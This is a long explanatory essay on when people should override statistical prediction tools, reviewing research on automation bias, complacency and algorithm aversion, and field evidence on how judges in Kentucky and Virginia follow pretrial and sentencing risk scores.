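A user with a poor record of overriding can therefore still be good at spotting real exceptions. Grove and Meehl raise this possibility but knew of no study in 1996 that addressed it. If experts do turn out to be good at this, Grove and Meehl recommend teaching them to override only past a high threshold. The last row shows that accuracy falls further if managers talk staff out of broken-leg overrides but do nothing about everyday disagreement.

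There is good evidence that inconsistency makes judgments less accurate. For each of the 29 judges, Goldberg fitted an equation that imitated the judge's ratings. Every equation predicted the patients' actual diagnoses better than the judge it imitated, because it applied the judge's own weights the same way each time. The gain is small, but Grove and Meehl note that it has appeared in 15 studies.

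A more recent paper, *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025), tests for private information directly. It studied five advisers at Georgia State University who had software that flagged students at risk. The advisers logged 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave, such as sending a student to career counseling. The test compares students who look alike in the data available to an algorithm. If the advisers knew nothing beyond that data and their help had no effect, whether one of these students received a given kind of help should be unrelated to how that student did later.

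There was a relationship for five kinds of help, and Schechtman and colleagues estimate that advisers plausibly drew on outside facts in two of every three interventions. The advisers' notes mention facts such as money trouble and personal circumstances. But passing the test doesn't prove expertise, because help given at random could produce the same relationship by changing students' results. Advisers also learn these facts by meeting regularly with the same students, which a judge with a few minutes per case can't do. Field data on overrides in courts and other agencies are a more direct test of whether professionals pick the right exceptions.

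### The case for judging the individual

Critics of Meehl's rule have better arguments than the theory about Jones's mother. One is that formulas extrapolate from past cases, while someone who understands causes can predict an event that has never happened. Grove and Meehl accept this for sciences such as astronomy. Such prediction requires a well-supported theory, access to the facts that the theory uses and accurate ways of measuring them, and in their view no social science has any of these. Their reply seems fair for forecasts of rearrest, but it doesn't apply to driving, where a person who sees a stalled car ahead knows enough physics to predict the collision. The exceptions in the two fatal Ford crashes were also plain physical facts that required no theory of human behavior.

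Rare events are a stronger argument for human judgment, and Grove and Meehl call it one of the few interesting arguments on that side. Each special fact may be too rare to include in a formula, but there are a great many of them. If there are 50, and each independently turns up in one case in 500, then nearly a tenth of all cases will have at least one. Designers can't easily add these facts to the formula, because a sample of 5,000 past cases would contain only about ten examples of each, and even ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways. So there will always be cases where a person can notice something important that the formula leaves out. But that person will also notice many things that don't matter, and each of these will feel like an exception too.

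Some departures from a tool have nothing to do with its forecast. A judge may accept that a defendant has a high chance of missing court and release them anyway, because the defendant's children would lose their home if the defendant were detained. Recht points out that doctors and judges often weigh benefits that the statistical evaluation left out. A judge who overrides the tool for this reason isn't claiming a broken leg, and the defendant's later failure to appear wouldn't show that the override was wrong. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the judge would still depart from the recommendation if the forecast were certain to be right. If not, the judge is making a rival forecast, and the break-even arithmetic applies.

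The last argument is that people should be judged as individuals. The psychologist Gordon Allport made this argument in 1942, in a passage Recht quotes from Meehl's book. Allport wrote that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. He argued that this delinquent either will or won't reoffend, and anyone who knew all the causes could say which.

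Grove and Meehl answer with the example of a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette. He must choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one with a single live round and the other with five. He will play only once, and the outcome may already be fixed, but nobody would say the choice of gun doesn't matter. Knowing all the causes would be better than knowing the odds, but nobody who forecasts human behavior knows them all.

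They concede that a harder problem remains, because a person belongs to many groups with different rates. Meehl's own chance of dying within a year depended on whether he was counted as a 75-year-old white man, as one with a damaged heart valve, or as one who also walked five miles a day. The usual advice is to use the narrowest group large enough to give a stable rate. But stability is a matter of degree, so choosing the group takes judgment, and reasonable people may choose differently.

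Grove and Meehl also reject the complaint that statistical prediction is degrading. They argue that a doctor who picks a less accurate method because it feels warmer is using the patient for the doctor's own emotional ends. This is convincing for patients, who want whatever is most likely to cure them, but less convincing for defendants. Detaining people based on their group's rates mainly serves the public, and a defendant who would have stayed arrest-free doesn't benefit from the tool's average accuracy. A right to be heard and to dispute the facts doesn't depend on whether hearings improve forecasts, so accuracy studies can't refute it. A court can honor that right and still use the formula for the forecast.

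### Does the scoring decide the winner?

Recht accepts the evidence that formulas outperform intuition but calls the contest "a rigged game". The possible outcomes are few, the data are machine-readable, and the score is an average over many cases. Under these conditions, Recht argues, statistical rules are more accurate than intuition "almost by definition".

The proof is short. Put everyone with the same recorded data into one group, and let *q* be the share of the group for whom the event happens. A method that uses only those data must make the same prediction, *p*, for everyone in the group. If *S*(*p*, 1) is the score for that prediction when the event happens and *S*(*p*, 0) the score when it doesn't, then

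average score for the group = *q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0)

In this expression, the best *p* depends only on the group's rate and the scoring method, not on any one person. If the score is the squared error, the best *p* is *q*. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the idea that the choice of measure determines the best procedure.

The proof is correct, but it covers only predictions from the same data. An expert who spots a real broken leg can still get a better average score. Imagine 1,000 professors who have the same values on the formula's inputs, of whom 900 go to the movies. Predicting 0.9 for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.090. Suppose 10 of the 100 who stay home have broken legs. An expert who predicts 0 for those 10 and 0.9 for the rest lowers the error to 0.082. Most of the 136 studies gave the experts extra data, so the experts could have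 beaten the formula this way. They rarely did, which is an empirical finding about experts and doesn't follow from how the predictions were scored.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviewed evidence that formulas can beat clinicians' intuition even when their weights are not optimized to fit the data. In an early study of parole in Illinois, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 favorable factors each man had, giving every factor the same weight. Recht reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favorable factors committed another crime, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five did. By Recht's figures, predictions based on this count were correct for 86% of the men predicted to succeed and 51% of those predicted to fail. The better result from two prison psychiatrists was 85% on the first measure and 51% on the second,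 and the psychiatrists left some men unclassified.

A 1941 study by Wittman, which Grove and Meehl describe, tests two of Recht's other conditions. Wittman predicted how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy, using five possible outcomes that ranged from full remission to no improvement. The scale had 30 items, many of them psychiatrists' own impressions of the patient, and Wittman set the weights by judgment, based on earlier research. Across all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatric staff about 45%. So "machine-readable" data can include a clinician's subjective rating, once it is recorded as a number. Recht adds that software can now process detailed health records, which widens the range of facts a formula could use. A fact that is too rare to have a track record will still be hard to weigh, even if software can read it.

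Recht's argument that formulas suit only some kinds of question is more convincing. Whether Jones will respond to therapy is a yes-or-no question, but what to do for Jones is open-ended, and Meehl himself thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions. A pretrial score likewise forecasts two or three events, so it can't show that a defendant who keeps missing court needs a ride. Averages also don't show whom the errors affect, and accuracy scores leave out any goal that nobody thought to measure.

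Formulas also go out of date. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems, while some medical risk assessments go unchanged for decades, though they can lose their value within years. If a county changes its bail law or starts texting people before their hearings, the old rates may be wrong for everyone at once. Grove and Meehl agree that such a major change calls for new data and an updated formula. They add that it also undermines the expert, whose experience also comes from before the change.

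## Why do people follow a tool that is wrong and reject one that is right?

Experts who overrule a formula usually don't improve on its predictions. Yet people also follow tools that are plainly wrong, even with better evidence in front of them. Much of the research on following bad advice comes from aviation, where a busy person supervises a machine, while much of the research on rejecting good advice comes from forecasting experiments, where a person compares a formula's answer with their own or someone else's. This difference in setting explains much of the apparent conflict between the findings.

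### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a tool's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It can lead to an *error of omission*, in which a person misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it. For example, a judge might skim past a serious threat in the police report because the violence flag is off. It can also lead to an *error of commission*, in which a person follows wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when a judge detains a defendant because of a score that includes someone else's conviction.

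Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied both errors with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, and Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students each flew eight flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned this group that the aid could make mistakes but the map and gauges were always right.

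The aid dealt correctly with 88 of the 100 events. It gave no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for the other six.

| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while people without it missed 3% of the same events. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and its users followed 65% of them. Only one user followed none, and 23% followed all six.

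In the 1999 study, participants with the aid got five more of the 100 events right than those without it. The aid's correct prompts gained them about 11 correct responses, and its failures lost them about six. According to the paper's abstract, participants without the aid outperformed those who had it, but that is true only of the 12 events where the aid failed. If people kept behaving the same way, the aid would have to fail on about one event in five before they did better without it. A tool can therefore be worth having even if it causes automation bias, at least when all errors are equally serious.

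Still, the participants did little better than if they had obeyed every prompt and done nothing else. That would have got them 88 right, and they averaged 88.7, even though they had a full set of accurate instruments on the same screen.

They also underestimated the aid's reliability. It was 94% reliable both at noticing events and in the instructions it gave, but the participants' average guess for each was about 82%. By the definitions used earlier, they trusted it too little but relied on it too much. It would be false to tell such users that their tool is less reliable than they think, and it might not change what they do.

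Professional pilots have made errors similar to those of students working for course credit, who may not care much about a simulated gauge. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a false engine-fire warning appeared. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

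### Where the attention goes

Aviation Today reports Skitka's suggestions for why a pilot would act against their own stated rule. They include a preference for mental shortcuts, a tendency to slack off when someone or something shares the work, and deference to a computer as an authority. These explanations are plausible, but they don't predict when the errors will occur. Experiments on *complacency*, which means monitoring a tool poorly because it seems to be working, are more helpful for that.

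In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, at a high or low level, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than those with the variable one. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied.

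The single-task result shows that people could see the failures and didn't assume that the routine would catch everything. They stopped looking when they had other things to do and the routine gave them no new reason to look. The result for constant reliability also suggests that a predictable tool can make people complacent even if it isn't excellent.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually discussed separately, overlap and reflect similar processes, with attention at the center. In their account, a user with several tasks checks the raw evidence less often because the tool usually handles it. When nothing bad happens, the user checks even less, a pattern known as learned carelessness. When the tool then fails to flag something, the user is looking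 elsewhere and misses it too, which is an error of omission.

Errors of commission are harder to explain in this way, because the tool's advice draws the user's attention to what needs checking. The user may act without looking at the other evidence, look at it without taking it in, or take it in and discount it. There is some evidence that people don't always take in what they look at. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated scenarios in a modern cockpit and then describe their decisions. The pilots were likely to "remember" seeing cues that would have confirmed the automation's message but had never appeared. Professionals may therefore sincerely but wrongly tell a reviewer that they checked a tool's advice.

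Adding a second person does not necessarily make up for inattention. Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs, all using the same fallible aid, and the pairs did not do significantly better. Across the experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to flag, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The second member of each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve, so this may be another case of divided attention. Each person may also have relied on the other, as well as the aid, to catch problems. In Skitka's first experiment, people who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds (the correlations were 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions). But they were asked about this after the flights and may have been explaining their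 behavior to themselves.

In the same experiment with pairs, participants whose training explained automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions (2.6 out of six, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training), but they missed just as many unflagged events. This would make sense if inattention is the cause, because a wrong instruction can prompt a trained user to check, whereas a user will notice an unflagged event only if they are already looking.

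### What automation takes away from its supervisor

A person who does notice a failure must still be able to do something about it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argues in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can undermine that ability. Her examples come mainly from industrial plants, where an operator watches an automatic process and takes over when it goes wrong.

Designers automate a task partly because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, which usually includes emergencies. Meanwhile, the operator gets less practice, and physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After enough time watching a screen, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Yet a takeover calls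 for more skill than normal operation did, because it usually happens when something unusual has gone wrong.

Operators also lose track of the current situation. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over suddenly from an automatic system has no time to do this and acts on very little information. The automation can even hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

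Bainbridge also writes, citing research from 1950, that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored efficiently when they had nothing else to do, but their sessions lasted only 30 minutes. The less often a tool fails, the more monitoring it resembles watching the display Bainbridge describes. Requiring the operator to keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

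Outside the control room, this clearly matters for drivers, whose attention is the subject of a later section. A judge who uses a risk score still hears the arguments and decides every case, so the skill of judging is less likely to fade. But a new judge who has always had scores may never learn to estimate risk without them. Bainbridge has a similar worry about industrial plants, where the first supervisors were former manual operators and later ones would not be.

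Bainbridge makes another argument that applies directly to courts. An organization often brings in a computer because human judgment isn't good enough for the task, then asks a human to judge whether the computer is right. The supervisor can't repeat the calculation and can only decide whether the result seems acceptable. If it doesn't, there is no obvious reason to trust the supervisor's impression over the computer's result. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", which is too strong for risk scores, because a judge who can't easily improve on the PSA's weights can still check whether the clerk entered the right criminal record.

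### Losing confidence after an error

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm when one would accept equally good or worse advice from a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey give an everyday example in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). A driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late will probably not dwell on the mistake. If a navigation device had suggested the detour, the driver might stop trusting the device.

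They tested this idea in five studies with about 2,400 participants. In one of them, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and forecast how well real business students had done, based on eight facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model used the same facts. Before the main task, the researchers randomly divided participants into four groups:

- One group made 15 forecasts and saw how accurate they were.
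- Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts and how accurate they were.
- A third group made 15 forecasts and saw both their own results and the model's.
- A control group skipped this stage.

Everyone then chose to be paid based on either their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, and had to use the same method for all ten. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentile points of the student's actual percentile.

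The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five studies. But people who had seen it perform had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had watched it outperform the human. The human forecaster was the participant in most of the studies but an anonymous stranger in one, so vanity alone can't explain the effect.

Some of this loss of confidence may be sensible. The researchers had introduced the model as sophisticated and the work of "thoughtful analysts", so participants who then saw it miss repeatedly had good reason to think less of it. Their mistake was in how they compared the model with themselves. People who had seen only the model's results had an excuse, because they didn't know how many errors they would make themselves, but people who had also seen their own results could compare the two. Dietvorst and colleagues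 conclude that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake.

The experiment made people choose one method for all ten forecasts, whereas a judge can usually follow most scores and override a few. Having to commit to one method may have made the model's known imperfections seem more threatening than they would if people could correct the worst ones. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by the same team, studies what happens when people can adjust a forecast, a remedy discussed in a later section. The paper also cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting and those that did made fewer forecasting errors. Firms that choose algorithms may differ in other ways, so the survey doesn't prove that the algorithms were responsible.

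### False alarms, confidence and the special case

Parasuraman and Riley blame much under-reliance on false alarms, which are hard to avoid. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 released defendants will be arrested for a violent crime. A flag that catches 12 of them and wrongly marks 10% of the other 980 will mark 110 people, 98 of them wrongly. The marked defendants still have an 11% chance of such an arrest, compared with 0.9% for everyone else. Many people find it hard to keep in mind that the flag is informative even though it is wrong for 89% of the people it marks.

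A stricter flag would identify fewer dangerous people, but judges might act on more of the true cases. Suppose the stricter flag marks 28 people, of whom 8 are true cases. If judges act on 80% of its warnings, they will respond to about six true cases. If false alarms had led them to act on only 30% of the more sensitive flag's warnings, they would have responded to fewer than four. The right setting therefore depends on how users react to false alarms, and a designer who considers only the tool's own error rates will tend to make it too sensitive.

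People may also reject good advice because they are confident in their own skill. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She connects this with pride and status as well as competence. Operators who keep their skills know they can take over if they have to, while a job spent watching is boring and still carries the responsibility.

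People also reject a tool because they believe their own case is special. Dietvorst and colleagues list this among the explanations scholars had offered for algorithm aversion, along with a desire for perfect forecasts and a belief that human forecasters improve with experience while algorithms don't. They note that most of these explanations rested on anecdote at the time. Still, the belief in special cases is understandable. A probation officer who has met a client's family rarely finds out how often such details have improved a prediction, so nothing corrects the feeling that they matter.

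### When people prefer the algorithm

By the late 2010s, many researchers assumed that people distrust algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the reverse in a series of experiments. In the simplest, 202 people estimated a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and estimated again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Some read that it was the average estimate of people in an earlier study, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. On average, people moved 0.45 of the distance from their first estimate to the advice when it was credited to the algorithm and 0.30 when it was credited to people, a measure called weight of advice.

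The same preference appeared when participants forecast the popularity of songs and guessed whom a stranger would find attractive. When Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, those researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's and still rely on it too little. The advice in the photograph experiment was the average of 415 estimates, which is likely to be far more accurate than one person's guess. By the formula given earlier for the best weight of advice, people should have moved nearly all the way to it. Those who thought it came from an algorithm moved further than those who thought it came from other people, but still less than halfway.

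People generally give too little weight to advice from anyone because they favor their own opinion. Logg and colleagues note that people typically move only 30 to 35% of the way toward another person's estimate, when averaging the two estimates would usually be more accurate. An experiment in which people choose between an algorithm and themselves therefore measures both distrust of algorithms and this general self-preference. When Logg and colleagues gave people that choice, the preference for the algorithm shrank. Comparing two outside advisers removes the self-preference and so gives a better test of attitudes to algorithms, and people mostly don't seem to object to algorithms as such.

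But a preference for one's own judgment can't explain the results of Dietvorst and colleagues, because people who had seen the model err were also less likely to choose it over a stranger's forecasts. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the control groups, who had seen no forecasts, chose the model more often than the human. They complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, when it is about how people react after seeing one make mistakes. The participants in the photograph experiment saw no mistakes. Seeing errors doesn't always put people off, however. In an older study of logic problems, people still preferred an "expert system" to a human adviser after seeing it err.

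The type of task seems to matter less consistently. In earlier studies, people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's, and a doctor's recommendation of an operation to a computer's. But people also preferred an algorithm for guessing whom someone would find attractive, so they do not simply accept algorithms for facts and reject them for matters of taste or feeling. The comparison with a doctor is hard to interpret, since a patient may reasonably think the doctor is the better judge.

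Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, a summary of Logg and colleagues' paper, reports another suggestion, that people may favor algorithms when deciding for others and humans when deciding for themselves. This is worth testing, but it doesn't fit very well with the photograph experiment, in which participants made their own estimates and an accurate answer entered them in a prize draw.

Expertise has a clearer effect. Logg and colleagues compared lay people with national security professionals who make forecasts regularly. The professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight, which reduced their accuracy. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study with a similar result, in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on a formula and did worse. These experts overestimated how much more they knew, although an expert who does know more should give advice less weight.

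But pilots are experts too, and they shut down a working engine because of one message. The difference may be whether the person has already formed an opinion. The forecasters had made their own estimates before they saw any advice, so they had something to defend. The pilots were busy flying, had no opinion about the engine, and received an instruction that seemed urgent. If this explanation is right, the same judge could ignore a correct score after reading the file and reaching a view, but adopt a wrong one when she has three minutes and sees the score first. None of these experiments tests that prediction directly.

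### Recent experiments

Newer work suggests that people differ widely in their attitudes to algorithms. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) found that people were about equally divided when they had to choose between a human decision-maker and an algorithm in a range of settings. Learning something about the algorithm persuaded a significant number to switch to it, but another significant number did not change their minds. An average level of "aversion" or "appreciation" may therefore describe very few people.

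In Liu and Sinchaisri's 2026 experiment, discussed earlier under measurement, the differences between advisers were small and unstable, which weakens the older case for a general preference for algorithms. Berger and colleagues' 2026 study, also discussed there, pooled data in which people accepted only about a third of a tool's corrections, which supports the older finding about self-preference.

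Von Felten and colleagues studied how people react to the pattern in a tool's errors. Forty-six British adults without medical training used two versions of a screening tool to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The researchers trained one version on equal numbers of cases of each disease. They trained the other on data in which dengue cases greatly outnumbered the rest, a problem called *class imbalance*, and it diagnosed dengue far too often. Each participant judged 60 patients with each version. The researchers chose the patients so that each version was right exactly half the time.

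With the balanced tool, participants accepted 55% of the corrections it offered (their RAIR) and kept 58% of their right answers when it was wrong (their RSR). With the unbalanced tool, they accepted only 12% of corrections and kept 75% of their right answers. Both tools made the same number of errors, so that number can't explain the difference. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some people noticed the unbalanced tool's lopsided pattern of errors and stopped taking its advice, which they compare to algorithm aversion.

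The comparison is only partly convincing. There was no human adviser, so the experiment can't show that people would have forgiven a doctor with the same habit. The trials also never revealed the right diagnosis, so participants had to infer that the tool was wrong from how implausible its advice seemed. The instructions gave them good reason to find it implausible, because they described dengue as "very rare", with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. But many of the patients shown with the unbalanced tool did have dengue. Someone who took the instructions seriously would have rejected many correct diagnoses, and RAIR counts each of those rejections as under-reliance.

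The two rates also suggest how well participants could tell right advice from wrong. For the balanced tool, the rates add up to 113%, which means that participants had some ability to do so. For the unbalanced tool, they add up to only 87%. Participants gave up a right answer in 25% of the cases where that tool was wrong, but accepted its answer in only 12% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong. On average, then, they resisted it more when it was right than when it was wrong. (Since there were three diseases to choose from, in some of the 25% they may have switched to an answer that neither they nor the tool had given.)

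Participants also picked up the tool's bias. Over the trials with the unbalanced tool, they diagnosed dengue increasingly often before seeing its advice, while such diagnoses became rarer with the balanced tool. This supports the older idea that reliance can grow without a conscious decision to trust. It also adds a route that the flight experiments didn't examine, since a user who rejects most of a tool's recommendations can still pick up its bias. For example, a detention officer who thinks a risk tool is too harsh might override it every week, yet gradually come to judge more people dangerous. The result needs repeating, because the study had 46 participants and the researchers added the analysis of change over time after registering their plan.

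### Mistake or sensible response?

Someone who fails to check a tool hasn't necessarily made a mistake in reasoning. Checking takes time, and it is worth doing only if

chance that the tool is wrong × chance that the check would reveal it × harm avoided > cost of checking

Suppose a tool is wrong in 6% of cases and a check reveals 80% of its errors. Checking is then worthwhile if the harm from an error is more than about 21 times the burden of a check. If the tool is wrong once in 1,000 cases, the harm must be more than 1,250 times the burden. So people should check a better tool less often, and a few missed errors don't prove that they were complacent. A judge with 50 cases in a morning would need more than four extra hours to spend five more minutes checking each score.

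By this standard, the behavior in the flight experiment still looks like a mistake. The gauges were on the same screen, so checking them took only a glance. If participants had been trading vigilance for better performance elsewhere, their steering should have improved, but Skitka found no significant difference. People with the aid also reported as much difficulty and effort as people without it. The complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues found is easier to defend, because it disappeared when people had nothing else to do. Reducing the workload of people like these might help more than telling them to be vigilant.

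Refusing to use a tool can be sensible for the same reason. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a system performed worse with computer assistance, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. An operator who switched off such an aid would seem to be under-relying on it but would be improving the result.

Fear of blame can lead people to reject or follow a tool regardless of how accurate they think it is. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research showing that people judge professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a human. A doctor may therefore avoid a diagnostic tool to protect their reputation, even if they know how accurate it is. A judge may face the opposite pressure. If a judge releases someone with a high risk score and that person commits a violent crime, news reports will probably mention the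 score, while few people will ever hear about a defendant who stayed in jail needlessly. Following the score protects the judge even when the judge thinks it is wrong.

Making people answer for their decisions may not improve how they use automation. In Mosier and colleagues' study, pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often against other evidence and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempt to impose accountability did not significantly change performance. Perhaps conscientiousness leads pilots both to feel accountable and to check their instruments, in which case holding everyone accountable won't make the other pilots conscientious.

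Finally, a tool can be designed to serve someone else's goal. The company that makes a warning system may be sued over a danger the system missed, while its customers have to deal with the false alarms. The company then has a reason to make the system more sensitive than users want, and users who ignore the weaker warnings are correcting for that. Judges make the same kind of correction when they keep departing from a release grid that officials set to hold down the jail population or to avoid any embarrassing release.

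## How often do courts, police and prisons follow a risk score?

Officials follow risk scores in anywhere from a minority of cases to nearly all of them. In Kentucky, the median judge overruled the default attached to a low or moderate risk score about two-thirds of the time, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. Spanish officials report that police keep the risk level that a domestic violence tool assigns in about 95% of cases.

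The most informative field studies compare decisions made with a score or recommendation to similar decisions made without one, because neither figure shows how much a tool changed what people decided.

### Kentucky: the same scores, with and without a recommendation

Before June 2011, Kentucky judges could see whether a tool rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high, but the rating came with no advice. In June 2011, a new policy required them to consider the rating and recommended against money bail (a sum that a defendant must post to leave jail) for anyone rated low or moderate.

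Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the results in 2018. In the first months, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, with a larger increase among those rated low or moderate risk (The Intercept, 2020). But more than half of the early gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

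Judges' decisions differed widely from the tool's recommendations even when the policy was new. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), summarizing Stevenson's study, notes that the tool recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only to 35% before it began to fall back. According to the American Constitution Society, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial on any terms rose only from 63% to 67%. Some of the defendants released without payment would probably have paid for their release under the old policy.

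Stevenson measured the effect of the whole policy. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tried to isolate the effect of the recommendations, using bail decisions from 2011 to 2013, when the method of calculating the scores did not change. High-risk defendants got no new recommendation, so they serve as a comparison group. Relative to them, low- and moderate-risk defendants received lenient bail about 50% more often after the policy began. (A rise from 26% to 39% of cases, for example, would be an increase of that size, and also a rise of 13 points.)

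That estimate is too high if some judges ignored the ratings until the policy made them look. Albright tested for this at the boundary between low and moderate risk. The rating changes at that point but the recommendation doesn't, so a jump in leniency there shows that judges are using the rating. By comparing the jump before and after June 2011, Albright estimated that judges had already used the ratings in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, the recommendations alone increased lenient bail by 30 to 40% in borderline cases.

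Another check used people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. A judge hardly needs a tool to see that such a person is low risk, so the rating adds almost no information. Yet lenient bail became about 15 percentage points more common for this group too.

Albright attributes the influence of a recommendation that contains no new information to blame. If a judge follows the recommendation and the defendant then commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed it. The results fit this explanation, and they rule out the idea that tools influence judges only by improving their forecasts. But they don't show that blame is the reason, because judges might also follow a default to save effort, or because they take it as a statement of what the state wants.

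In another version of the paper, Albright reports that some judges followed the recommendations more closely than others, and that this widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with identical scores received lenient bail. Recommendations that treat defendants alike can have this effect if the judges who follow them see different defendants from the judges who don't.

### Virginia: a recommendation that judges could ignore

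Virginia uses a risk tool at sentencing, as at least 28 states did by 2019. The state had abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime, and it wanted to free prison beds by diverting the lowest-risk quarter of nonviolent offenders to probation or a shorter jail term. Its sentencing commission built a points score to predict whether an offender would be convicted of a new felony within three years. From July 2002, courts statewide used it for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses who had no violent convictions and whose sentencing guidelines called for jail or prison. If a person scored below the cutoff, the cover sheet sent to the judge had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment".

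Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people who scored just below the cutoff, and so were recommended for diversion, with people who scored just above it. The two groups are nearly alike except for the recommendation, so a difference in their sentences shows its effect. Those just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation clearly influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion received it.

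Across all eligible defendants, the tool did not change the incarceration rate or the average sentence. Judges gave less time to people with low scores and more to people with high ones, and the changes canceled out. This shift should have reduced crime if the scores had helped judges identify the people most likely to reoffend, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did.

One reason was that judges have long shown mercy to young defendants, while the score counts youth heavily against them because young people reoffend more often. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their relative sentence length by 12%. In a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation, the increases were 15 percentage points and 53%. A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old who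 has a high score may accept the forecast and disagree only with the tool's recommendation.

The racial pattern is harder to attribute to a different legal goal. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities in sentencing, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts where the tool had the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores. Judges were also more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same score.

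In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) again conclude that judges departed from the recommendations systematically and that the tool brought no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, marital status and employment were associated with lenient departures in the study, while being Black was associated with longer sentences. According to the simulation, full compliance would have shortened sentences and reduced incarceration but slightly increased reoffending, which is roughly the trade-off the legislature had in mind. The simulation assumes, however, that the people judges locked up would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had good reasons for choosing whom to lock up, full compliance would have led to more crime than the simulation predicts.

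Virginia's judges also used the tool less over time. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that they didn't find it useful. Learned carelessness would have led them to defer to it more as it became routine. Kentucky's early gains faded similarly, so in both states the tool's influence looked larger in the first months after adoption than it turned out to be.

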